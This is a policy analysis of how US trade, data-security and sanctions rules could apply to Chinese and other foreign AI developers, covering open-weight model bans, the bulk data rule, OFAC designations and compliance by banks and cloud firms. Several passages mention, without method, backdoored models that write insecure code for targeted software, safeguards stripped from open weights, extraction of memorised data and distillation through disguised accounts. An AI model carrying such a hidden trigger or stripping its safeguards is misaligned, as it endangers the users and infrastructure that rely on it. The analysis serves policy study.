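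The rules seem to cover the use of these models, since a Chinese company developed them and "use" of such technology counts as a transaction, but the foreign interest is hard to find. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. The department would probably have to rely on the developer's public licence, which may require very little of users. One commenter on the 2024 rule had asked the department to define "interest" so that trivial ones would not count. The department declined, and answered that a trivial interest would not be enough for a review unless the technology also came from an adversary's supplier. Qwen does come from such a supplier, so even a trivial interest could be enough for a review of a company's use of it.

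A foreign interest is easier to show while the developer is distributing the weights through an American website. Once that distribution ends, a ban on running existing copies would be easiest to defend if the developer still provides something, such as paid support or regular updates.

The department would also need to say what the risk is. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the chance of user data going straight to China, so the spying argument from the Kaspersky case mostly doesn't apply. The remaining risk is that the developer trained the model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code when it recognises an American bank's software. Neither the developer's nationality nor a few ordinary tests would prove that. An order limited to power stations and banks could rely more on the scale of the possible damage, but evidence about the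 particular model would still strengthen it.

These rules would do much less about people who deliberately misuse a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools, and that anyone could strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. It also described attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban would make DoorDash stop using such models, but a criminal abroad could keep his copy, and he would have no American licence for the government to revoke. Removing the files from American hosting sites might make them a little harder to find, but sites in other countries would still have them.

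Any ban would need to give companies a realistic period to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, about twice as long as Kaspersky's customers had before their updates stopped. The department has the power to demand reports, and could use it before choosing a date to find out which models American cloud companies and infrastructure operators are running. Spending figures would not show this, because the models are free to download.

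### An American product built on Chinese weights

Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, was the third company in the House investigation. When an American developer retrains a Chinese model and sells the result under its own name, customers may not know where the model came from. The developer might argue that its own engineers made the product and that Alibaba or Moonshot supplied only a component.

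That argument probably would not settle whether the rule applies. In its comments on the 2024 rule, the department said it could review software that an American had developed together with an adversary-controlled company. Downloading a published model is not really joint development, since the Chinese laboratory may not know the American company exists. But the rule covers technology that an adversary's company "designed" or "developed", and much of what a retrained model can do still comes from the original training. The American company's argument gets stronger as it rebuilds more of the model, but no rule specifies how much is enough.

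The connected-vehicle rule avoids this difficulty by regulating the component, so a carmaker cannot escape it by putting an American badge on a car with a Chinese driving system. A similar rule for AI could forbid companies to sell products built on Chinese models to power stations, hospitals and banks, and require sellers to declare which model a product uses. That would carry out part of what the chairmen want. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include a list of components for AI products and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The government can control its own contracts through purchasing rules, so it would need the ICTS rules mainly for private infrastructure.

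The vehicle rule also shows how hard it would be to write exceptions for AI. It exempts open-source software if anybody can read, change and share the complete source code, but the exemption ends if a company modifies the code for its own product and keeps the changes private. Most open-weight developers publish the weights but not everything needed to reproduce the model, such as the training data, so it is unclear whether their models should count as open. If they did, an unaltered copy of Qwen would be exempt, while Airbnb's private, customised version would not. This distinction makes some sense for cars, because other programmers can inspect shared code for hidden faults, but less for AI, because nobody can find a hidden fault just by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model.

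The rule also exempts software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese or Russian company maintains or changes it afterwards. A similar exception would spare companies like DoorDash an expensive replacement, but it would leave in place any fault the developer put in the weights before the cutoff.

### Conditions instead of a ban

The secretary can allow a product if its supplier accepts measures to reduce the risk. A Chinese chatbot might stay on the market if an independent American company ran it on American servers, let auditors test each new version and kept the developer's staff away from user data. The secretary could ban the product if the supplier broke the agreement. These conditions suit a hosted model because somebody has to keep operating it, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee how thousands of people will use their copies.

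The 2026 tariff ruling leaves these powers almost untouched, because the ICTS rules prohibit transactions or attach conditions to them and raise no revenue.

### Why the rules miss American AI

The rules cover technology that comes into the United States from an adversary. The department confirmed in 2024 that "importation" does not include exports, and every review requires a supplier with ties to an adversary. If Chinese hackers open accounts with an American developer and use its model to break into a bank, the supplier is American, so the secretary cannot use these rules against the developer or its service. The rules also do not apply if an American model fails in an American hospital, unless somebody under an adversary's control developed part of the model or helps to run it.

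The rules could cover a stolen American model. If a Chinese company stole an American developer's weights and offered the model to American customers, it would be supplying the technology, and the secretary could ban the service. The same would be true of a Chinese model trained on answers taken from American ones, which the House chairmen say has happened on a large scale. A ban would keep the copy out of the American market but would not stop the company from using it elsewhere.

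The Commerce Department uses export control law for technology leaving the United States. In November 2026 it restricted exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made this change by amending the export regulations, not part 791, although the same bureau runs the ICTS reviews.

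## What does the bulk data rule stop?

The bulk data rule stops Americans from selling large collections of Americans' personal data to buyers in China and five other countries. It also requires security measures before people or companies from those countries can work with such data through a job, a supply contract or an investment. The rule can deprive a Chinese laboratory of some training data, but it does not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

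In *Executive Order 14117* (2024), President Biden expanded the 2019 supply-chain emergency rather than declaring a new one, and told the attorney general to write regulations against deals that would give hostile countries access to sensitive data. The resulting rule is in part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations and took effect on 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes its provisions as "effectively export controls". They cover foreign access to American data, while the ICTS rules cover foreign technology coming into the country.

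### Covered persons

The final rule, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), lists six *countries of concern*: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It restricts dealings with their governments and with *covered persons*, who include:

- companies that have their main place of business in one of those countries or are organised under its law;
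- other foreign companies in which those countries or covered persons hold at least half the ownership;
- foreigners who live mainly in one of those countries, or who work for its government or for a covered company;
- anyone the attorney general designates for acting on behalf of such a country or being under its control.

The bulk data rule depends more on where people live and work than on their citizenship. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco counts as an American, so an American laboratory can let her handle the data. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company also counts as American, but it may not sell the data to its parent. The ICTS rules would probably cover a Singapore laboratory with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder, but the bulk data rule would not unless the attorney general designated the laboratory.

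### How much data counts as "bulk"

Most of the rule applies only above a certain number of people or devices:

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as analyses of proteins or RNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
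| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count adds up all deals between the same two parties over the previous 12 months. Suppose an American hospital group licenses the health records of 6,000 patients to a laboratory in Shenzhen in March, and those of 5,000 other patients in October. The total is 11,000, so the October deal breaks the rule. If the second batch covered only 3,000 patients, the total would be 9,000 and the rule would not apply, though medical privacy law still might. But if the records also showed the precise location of each patient's phone, the lowest threshold for any data in the set would apply, which is 1,000.

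The rule also covers anonymous and encrypted data, so a seller cannot avoid it by removing names. Records without names can still identify people. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) describes how *New York Times* reporters in 2019 obtained supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans' phones and used them to follow a senior Defense Department official from the Pentagon to his home.

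No minimum applies to *government-related data*, which includes precise locations at listed government sites and sensitive personal data that a seller markets as being about federal employees or soldiers. In 2023 researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 service members, some of which included health conditions, for 12 to 32 cents each. A broker who advertised a list of soldiers and sold their health details to a Chinese company would now break the rule, even if the list covered only fifty people.

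The rule does not cover data that is lawfully available to the public through widely distributed media. A Chinese laboratory can therefore keep collecting most of its training text from the open internet.

### Prohibited and restricted deals

*Prohibited transactions* are unlawful without a licence or an exemption. The main one is data brokerage, which means selling data, licensing it or making a similar commercial deal when the buyer did not collect the data from the people it describes. The rule is stricter about bulk genomic and other large-scale biological data, and about blood or tissue samples that could yield it. An American company may not give a covered person access to these even through a job, a supply contract or an investment.

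*Restricted transactions* are vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a covered person access to other kinds of bulk data or to government-related data. They are lawful if the American company follows security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains that these requirements are designed to keep the covered person from getting at the data. In effect, a company may hire someone in Beijing if it keeps the records away from them. Small passive investments are not restricted transactions, so a Chinese investor can buy a few shares in a listed AI company.

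The rule also has exemptions for banking, telecommunications, drug approvals, routine dealings within a corporate group and work under a federal grant. The grant exemption can be surprisingly wide. In one of the rule's examples, a hospital with a federal grant for genomic research lawfully gives bulk genomic data to a covered foreign laboratory as part of the project.

### Selling a training set

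The codified text of the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* includes an example in which an American company collects the precise locations of its self-driving cars. It sells the data in bulk to its parent company, which is in a country of concern and wants to develop AI. The sale is prohibited as data brokerage. The exemption for corporate groups does not apply, because it covers matters such as payroll and customer support, not product development.

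The department reads IEEPA's information exemption as narrowly as OFAC does, so under the rule the exemption does not cover a dataset that an American company makes to a Chinese laboratory's specifications.

The rule makes it harder, but still possible, to sell bulk data to a covered person through another country. An American who sells the data to a French company must make it promise not to resell the data to a covered person, and must report any suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. The rule doesn't cover selling the same data to another American company, because no foreign person or company has an interest in the deal.

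The rule also does not stop people from sharing data for free. In another of its examples, an American researcher and a researcher in a country of concern exchange bulk genetic data while writing a paper together. No one pays for the data, so the exchange is not data brokerage. If a university in that country gave the American a grant on condition that she share the data, the deal would be unlawful.

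### Working with the training data

In one Department of Justice example, an American financial company wants to hire a data scientist who lives in a country of concern to develop an AI assistant for its customers. The job is a restricted transaction because it would let the scientist download customers' financial records in bulk. In another example, a project manager's job is restricted because the manager would oversee a database of face scans for training facial-recognition software. The company made the scans from public photographs on social media, so data derived from public material can still be sensitive.

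The security requirements might defeat the purpose of some AI jobs. The financial company could perhaps let the scientist build the assistant with invented customer records, but not if the work depended on reading the real ones.

If an American hospital paid for a chatbot hosted in China and used it to summarise 12,000 patients' records, the deal would be a vendor agreement, and the hospital would have to keep the Chinese company from reading the records. It is hard to see how it could, since the company's model must process them. If the hospital instead ran a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines, no covered person would have access to the records and the rule would not apply.

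The rule seems to do little about what Americans tell a Chinese chatbot about themselves. Data brokerage does not include data a company collects directly from the people concerned, and one user's own details are far below every threshold. A Chinese company could collect a great deal of data this way without buying any from an American company.

### A chatbot that repeats its training data

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them in response to certain questions. In the Federal Register example, the American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The subsidiary knows or should know that subscribers could extract the records, so selling the subscription to the parent is prohibited data brokerage, even though disclosing records is not the chatbot's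 main purpose.

This is the closest the rule comes to controlling a model. An American developer that trained a model on bulk medical records would have good reason to test whether it repeats them before selling access in China. But the developer could comply by retraining the model without the records. The rule would then no longer restrict sales of access to it, even if the model could still help a customer attack a water utility.

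It is less clear whether the rule applies if the developer gives the model away. Someone in China could download the weights and spend months extracting records from them. Data brokerage requires a sale, a licence of access or a similar commercial deal, and the department's example of the two researchers suggests that free sharing falls outside it. A free release made for commercial reasons might still be covered. If free release is lawful, the rule is stricter about a subscription the developer can cancel than about weights it can't recall.

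### Audits and records

Since 6 October 2025, an American company that engages in restricted transactions has had to keep a written compliance programme that an officer certifies each year. It must log what data is involved, who the other parties are and what they will use the data for. An independent auditor must check the arrangements every year, and the company must keep its records for ten years. Companies must also report within 14 days when they turn down an offer of prohibited data brokerage.

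The Justice Department can demand sworn reports and documents about transactions under the rule. If officials suspected that a Chinese contractor had copied medical records from an American AI developer, they could learn from the logs which records the contractor worked with and why. But the auditor examines the security of the data and does not test what the model can do. A developer with no vendors, staff or investors from the six countries would not need an audit.

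### Enforcement and lawsuits

TechTarget reported that the Justice Department would "not prioritize civil enforcement actions" until 8 July 2025. The department published a compliance guide and answers to common questions in April 2025. That September it added its first new answer, on how to report somebody else's violation, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Posts New FAQ for the Bulk Data Rule*.

Anderson and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm White & Case, wrote in August 2026 that enforcement was active, but the cases they describe are all private lawsuits. Five days later, Licata wrote that the programme had "largely remained inert" since April 2025, and urged the department to bring its first civil enforcement actions. Although he helped to build the programme and wants more money for it, his account is more specific. The department estimated that it needed about $15 million a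 year for the programme, and the administration's 2027 budget request included no money for it.

Licata also points to 33 data brokers that told California they had sold or shared data in 2025 with "foreign actors", which the state defines to include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These disclosures would be an obvious place for an investigator to start, but they do not prove that anyone broke the federal rule, because some of the sales may have happened before April or involved too little data.

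Private plaintiffs have moved faster than the government. The rule does not let individuals sue, so the plaintiffs rely on the federal wiretap law. That law normally allows a company to intercept a communication if one party consents, but not if it does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to companies linked to countries of concern was such a wrong because it violated the bulk data rule.

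On 16 June 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*. The plaintiffs can now demand evidence from the company, though the court has not found that Index Exchange broke the rule. Similar suits against Xandr and Google are pending in California. If the theory succeeds, AI companies that pass users' conversations to Chinese vendors could face large claims even if the Justice Department does nothing.

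A future president could also revoke Executive Order 14117. Licata wants Congress to turn the rule into a statute, as it did in December 2025 with limits on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. A separate 2024 law would remain in force if the order were revoked. It bars data brokers from transferring sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if they did not collect the data themselves, but it would not replace the rule's limits on jobs and investments.

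### How much it helps against dangerous AI

The rule probably does more to limit what a hostile government can do with a model than to stop it from building one. An intelligence service could use AI to search location and financial records for soldiers to track or officials to blackmail. In April 2026 the American military command for the Middle East confirmed reports that adversaries were using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. Cutting off bulk sales would make this kind of work harder no matter which model the adversary used.

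The rule would do much less to keep dangerous skills out of a model. Laboratories can teach a model to find software flaws without medical records. The rule covers human genetic data but excludes pathogen-specific data within it, so it would not stop an American company from selling data on the viruses found in patients' samples to a Chinese laboratory.

The rule also excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret, so it does not cover some of the most useful training material. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes American companies that build specialised data for AI developers and warns that such data is reaching Chinese laboratories. A company could sell a Chinese laboratory 50,000 expert solutions to hacking exercises without breaking the bulk data rule, as long as they contained no sensitive personal data.

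Dagher thinks the government could stop such sales under existing law. IEEPA is one possible basis, because a Chinese buyer would have an interest in the contract. The president would need a new order, since Executive Order 14117 covers only personal and government-related data. The information exemption would be less of an obstacle if the order covered only exercises that an American company writes to the buyer's specifications.

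## What have sanctions on foreign AI and surveillance companies achieved?

Sanctions have deprived foreign AI and surveillance companies of American investors, customers and suppliers, but have seldom stopped them from operating. SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, replaced American investors with Chinese ones within weeks. The spyware maker Intellexa was still selling its product more than a year after OFAC froze its property. The US government does not appear to have tried a full freeze on a leading Chinese AI laboratory, so predictions about the effects of such a freeze have to rely on these smaller cases.

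### Three different lists

Journalists often write that Washington has "blacklisted" a company without saying which list it is on. Three lists matter most here:

| List | Legal basis | What it stops | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's blocked persons (the SDN List) | Mostly IEEPA orders | Almost all dealings with Americans; property in the United States is frozen | Only what OFAC licenses or the law exempts |
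| OFAC's Chinese military-industrial companies (the NS-CMIC List) | An IEEPA order of 2020, amended in 2021 | Americans buying or selling the company's publicly traded securities | Buying its products, selling to it and handling its payments |
| The Commerce Department's Entity List | Export control law | Sending the company goods, software or technology that the export rules cover, without a licence | Investing in it, lending to it and buying its products |

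The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to the Entity List in November 2026 because officials saw a risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), anyone sending Megaspeed items covered by the export rules now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. American banks may still lend the company money, which an OFAC designation would forbid.

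A company can be on more than one list, which makes it hard to tell which listing hurt it. OFAC put nine Chinese technology companies under the investment ban in December 2021, and all nine were already on the Entity List, as JD Supra's *End-of-Year Sanctions Target Chinese Supply Chains and AI, Quantum Computing, and Biotechnology* points out.

### SenseTime, Megvii and the investment ban

The U.S. Treasury added SenseTime to the investment-ban list on 10 December 2021 under Executive Order 13959, over facial-recognition software that could pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong for up to $767 million. The ban delayed the listing by about two weeks, and SenseTime excluded American buyers, but it still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, much of it from Chinese state-backed funds.

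SenseTime's later results were poor, but the investment ban probably was not the main reason. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.8 billion in 2022 and 3.4 billion in 2023, according to its annual reports. Most of the 2022 drop came from lower sales of surveillance systems to Chinese cities, which were short of money during the pandemic and the property slump. The ban did not stop anyone from buying those systems. The older export restrictions may have made SenseTime's computing more expensive. Revenue recovered to 3.8 billion yuan in 2024 as sales of generative AI doubled, and that year the company sold new shares for about HK$4.8 billion (roughly $600 million).

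The ban could still have made capital more expensive by removing some possible buyers of the shares, though that effect is hard to measure. The shares lost nearly half their value on one day in June 2022, for example, but early investors first became free to sell that same day.

Six days after listing SenseTime, OFAC added eight more companies, including Megvii and CloudWalk, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). All eight supported the biometric surveillance of minorities in China, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021). Americans were barred from buying CloudWalk's securities from 14 February 2022, and those who already held them had until 16 December to sell, according to BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021).

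Megvii never listed its shares. It applied in Hong Kong in 2019 and in Shanghai in 2021, and withdrew the Shanghai application in November 2024. Megvii's losses, its complicated corporate structure and tighter Chinese listing rules probably did more than the sanctions to prevent a listing. CloudWalk came under the same investment ban on the same day and still raised about 1.7 billion yuan in Shanghai five months later.

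An investment ban of this kind would also have little effect on a private laboratory such as DeepSeek, because it covers only publicly traded securities. The government has separate rules on private American investment in Chinese AI.

### Intellexa

Intellexa is a group of companies that sells Predator, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. On 5 March 2024, OFAC sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with one other person and five companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) accused the group of supplying technology that customers had used against American officials, journalists and policy experts. Willkie's *OFAC targets commercial surveillance tools* (2024) explains that the legal basis was Executive Order 13694, the 2015 hacking order. OFAC sanctioned five more people and another company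 that September. According to CyberScoop, an official told reporters that the new round showed companies could not escape through "corporate structures and shell games".

Activity involving Intellexa's Predator spyware fell in 2024. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future then found that Intellexa's customers had returned with new servers that were harder to trace. By June 2025 they had seen signs of customers in more than a dozen countries, including a new customer in Mozambique. In December 2025 Google's security researchers wrote that Intellexa was still selling its tools despite the sanctions, and Amnesty International described a recent attempt to infect the phone of a human rights lawyer in Pakistan.

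OFAC's sanctions may not have caused even the temporary fall. Intellexa's Greek and Irish companies had been on the Entity List since July 2023, according to Dawn (2024). Journalists and Amnesty published a large investigation of the group that October, and researchers later exposed the addresses of Predator's servers, which forced customers to replace them regardless of the sanctions. The sanctions probably made it harder for Intellexa to use ordinary banks and suppliers, but the group is private and its accounts do not show how much this cost it.

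Sanctions on individual managers may have had a clearer effect. On 30 December 2025 OFAC removed three people from its list: Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz. A Treasury official told Reuters that the three had asked for reconsideration and shown they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If that is right, the sanctions gave experienced people a reason to leave. But Predator was still on sale when they came off the list, so their departure had not ended the business.

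### Integrity Technology Group and other hacking cases

OFAC blocked the Beijing security company Integrity Technology Group on 3 January 2025 under the 2015 executive order on hacking. Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had used infrastructure linked to the company to break into American networks between 2022 and 2023, according to Kharon's *Treasury Sanctions Publicly Traded Cyber Firm With Ties to Malicious Chinese Hackers*. The company denied the accusation and told the Shanghai exchange, where its shares trade, that the sanctions would not materially affect it because it did no business in the United States.

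Integrity had an obvious reason to reassure its shareholders, but its explanation is plausible because a freeze does little to a company with no American property, customers or suppliers. An earlier FBI operation, in September 2024, probably disrupted the hacking more than the sanctions did. With a court's permission, the bureau took control of Integrity's network of more than 200,000 infected devices and removed the malicious software from them.

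In January 2025, OFAC also designated a Sichuan company over the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone networks, and that March it designated the hacker Zhou Shuai and his company. In August 2025, American and allied security agencies warned that hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon were still breaking into networks around the world. Sanctions may discourage a contractor who wants to travel or sell abroad, but these contractors also sold to the Chinese government.

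The Russian broker Operation Zero offered million-dollar rewards for ways to break into American software, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. OFAC blocked it in February 2026. Four months earlier, an executive at an American defence contractor had pleaded guilty to selling it secret hacking tools, so his prosecution had cut off one of its suppliers before the sanctions began.

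### Stolen AI secrets

The Operation Zero case was also the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. Congress passed the act in 2022 to punish foreigners who carry out or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. The act is separate from IEEPA but uses IEEPA's blocking power.

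The government used the act in an AI case on 19 October 2026, when the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up in Shanghai, and four other entities. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, was a Google engineer who had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The other four entities were MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for shares, and three investment funds or partnerships linked to MiraclePlus. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) puts all five on the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List. Their property is blocked, but a bank that checked only the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List would miss them.

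It is too early to judge the result. Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Two of the blocked funds have "RMB" in their names, which suggests that they invest in Chinese currency and depend less on American banks. The designations could still prompt other Chinese investors to ask where a founder's technology came from. That might discourage theft more than freezing the assets of a start-up that a court case had already exposed.

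### Copying models by mass querying

A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Researchers use it legitimately, but American officials object to Chinese companies using disguised accounts to do it on a very large scale. Six of these companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

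The government has mostly answered with threats. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a White House official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the department to do so.

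Diplomacy is one reason for the delay. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

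It is also uncertain whether the 2022 act applies, because it covers only the theft of trade secrets. A developer could argue that an answer sold to any paying customer is not secret. The government could reply that the hidden reasoning behind the answer is secret and that the customer obtained it by fraud. A House committee has approved a bill to address this problem, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders. Critics quoted in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) object that the bill relies too much on breaches of companies' terms of service. They would require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic copying. That seems a better test, because a company can change its terms at any time.

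Technical defences may work faster than sanctions. In October 2026 Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. These are the company's own figures, and copiers may move to less protected models. Sanctions would not stop the copying by themselves either, because copiers already hide their identities. An American developer would still have to discover, for example, that an account in Singapore belonged to a blocked laboratory in Beijing.

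### What designation would do to a dangerous developer

If OFAC designated a Chinese laboratory whose hosted model guides people through attacks on water utilities, the laboratory would lose any American bank accounts and most dollar payments, because even a dollar transfer between two foreign companies usually passes through a bank in New York. The harm would depend on where its customers are. MiniMax told investors before its Hong Kong listing that it earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China. A laboratory that sells mainly to Chinese companies could keep doing business in yuan.

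American cloud companies would have to stop serving the laboratory, and any model it ran on their machines would go offline until the laboratory moved it. Data centre operators in Singapore or Malaysia might refuse the business, since many sanctions orders let OFAC designate anyone who materially helps a blocked company. Operators in China would probably accept it. American officials could then no longer demand the service's usage logs, as they can when a company in Virginia hosts it.

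Americans on the laboratory's staff would have to leave, including those living in Beijing. This can happen quickly. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories, and within days some companies told American employees to stop work. The loss would matter most to a laboratory that relied on a few senior Americans, but most Chinese laboratories employ mainly Chinese researchers.

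The Commerce Department put Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. A year later Zhipu raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and announced an image model that it had trained entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. It has also kept releasing open-weight models, including the one that House investigators said could build complete cyberattack tools. An OFAC freeze would go further than the Entity List by also barring American investors and customers. But Chinese investors could still finance Zhipu, Huawei could still sell it chips, and people would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

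Tighter controls on computing power might do more than an asset freeze. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that Chinese developers were in serious trouble because of a new Commerce Department rule and American companies' defences against copying, neither of which is an IEEPA sanction.

A designation would do far more damage to a careless laboratory in Paris. The French developer Mistral, for example, has raised money from American funds and from the chip company Nvidia, and sells through American cloud companies. A laboratory like that could lose its investors, chips and customers at once, so even a credible threat might persuade it to withdraw a model. But France would see such a threat as a hostile act, so American officials would probably do better to ask the French government to intervene first.

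## Would banks, cloud providers and app stores carry out an order?

Most banks, cloud providers and app stores would carry out an order. An American company that keeps serving a blocked customer risks a penalty even if it made an honest mistake, and it has strong protection against a lawsuit if it cuts the customer off. But companies can only carry out an order if they know who their customers are, and cloud companies often know little more than an email address and a payment method. When companies are unsure who a customer is, they tend to cut off too many people.

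### Why companies obey

OFAC has no staff inside banks or data centres. It publishes the name of a person or company, and every American who deals with them has to stop. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, OFAC can bring a penalty case even when the violator acted without knowledge or intent, though either makes the case more serious.

Penalties can add up quickly because the fixed maximum of $377,700 applies to each violation. A payment processor that passed on 1,000 $20 subscription payments to a blocked AI laboratory would have handled only $20,000, but the theoretical maximum penalty would be $377.7 million.

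Companies have a defence if the rule was unclear. In 2019 a Texas judge cancelled a $2 million penalty against ExxonMobil because OFAC had not given fair notice that the company's conduct was forbidden. An AI order that told cloud companies to stop hosting "dangerous models", without saying which ones, would have the same weakness.

Section 1702(a)(3) protects companies that comply with an order. Suppose a cloud company ends a contract because OFAC has designated the customer, and the customer sues. Under the section, compliance is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the company's obligation, and no court may hold anyone liable for relying on the order in good faith. The protection should last even if a judge later strikes the order down, because it depends on the company's good faith.

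Foreign courts do not have to respect that protection. A 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese companies sue businesses that carry out foreign sanctions against them, so an American company with factories or customers in China could be sued there for obeying OFAC.

### The first day

Suppose OFAC designates a Chinese laboratory whose model guides users through attacks on water utilities. The laboratory has $2 million in a New York bank, rents servers in Virginia, sells subscriptions by card and offers a phone app. The companies providing these services are legally required to stop dealing with the laboratory immediately, but how fast each one acts depends on its own systems.

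The bank would probably act first. American banks must already verify their customers' identities, and their software compares names and payments with OFAC's list. A large bank could load the new name and stop an outgoing transfer before noon. It would move the $2 million into a blocked account and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

The cloud provider might need the afternoon to find the laboratory's account, because the laboratory may have rented the servers through a Singapore subsidiary that OFAC did not list. The 50 Percent Rule covers a subsidiary the laboratory owns, but software that checks only for listed names would miss it. Once staff find the account, they can suspend it and shut down the machines within minutes. They are not allowed to delete the files or let the laboratory download them, because the files are blocked property.

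The payment processor would stop new charges and freeze any money it had not yet paid out to the laboratory. Subscription renewals due that night would fail. A customer who had bought a year's subscription that morning might not get a refund without a licence, because the laboratory has an interest in the money.

By evening the app store could remove the app and withhold the laboratory's share of sales. That would stop new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it if the model also ran on servers in China. To prevent that, internet carriers would have to block the traffic, and judges in the TikTok cases found that kind of measure unlawful.

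App stores are unlikely to keep a banned app up to test the information exemption. Apple and Google removed TikTok when the 2024 TikTok law took effect in January 2025. President Trump promised not to enforce the law, and TikTok's service was back within a day, but the two stores did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. The penalties under that law were much larger than IEEPA's usual ones, but the episode suggests that app stores want more than a president's public promise before they ignore a ban.

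### When screening fails

Two settlements show how a blocked customer can stay connected for years without anyone at headquarters deciding to help it.

In OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019), Apple agreed to pay $466,912 for dealing with SIS, a Slovenian app developer that the Treasury had listed under its drug-trafficking sanctions. Apple's records listed the company as "SIS DOO" and the Treasury's list as "SIS d.o.o.", and Apple's screening tool did not match the two. OFAC found that Apple missed the listing for over two years, although the addresses were the same. SIS's apps then passed to two other companies. According to the law firm Willkie (2019), Apple suspended payments to one but kept paying the other, and made 47 payments in all after the listing. These sanctions come from a different statute, but an app store would use the same screening for an IEEPA order.

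Microsoft's case was larger. OFAC (2023) found 1,339 apparent violations, in which Microsoft supplied $12.1 million of software and services between 2012 and 2019 to blocked Russian companies and to users in places under sanctions, such as Crimea and Iran. Resellers had not always told Microsoft who the final customers were. Microsoft's screening also missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script and subsidiaries of blocked companies that were not themselves on the sanctions list. Some employees in Russia used a pseudonym to supply a customer that Microsoft had already rejected.

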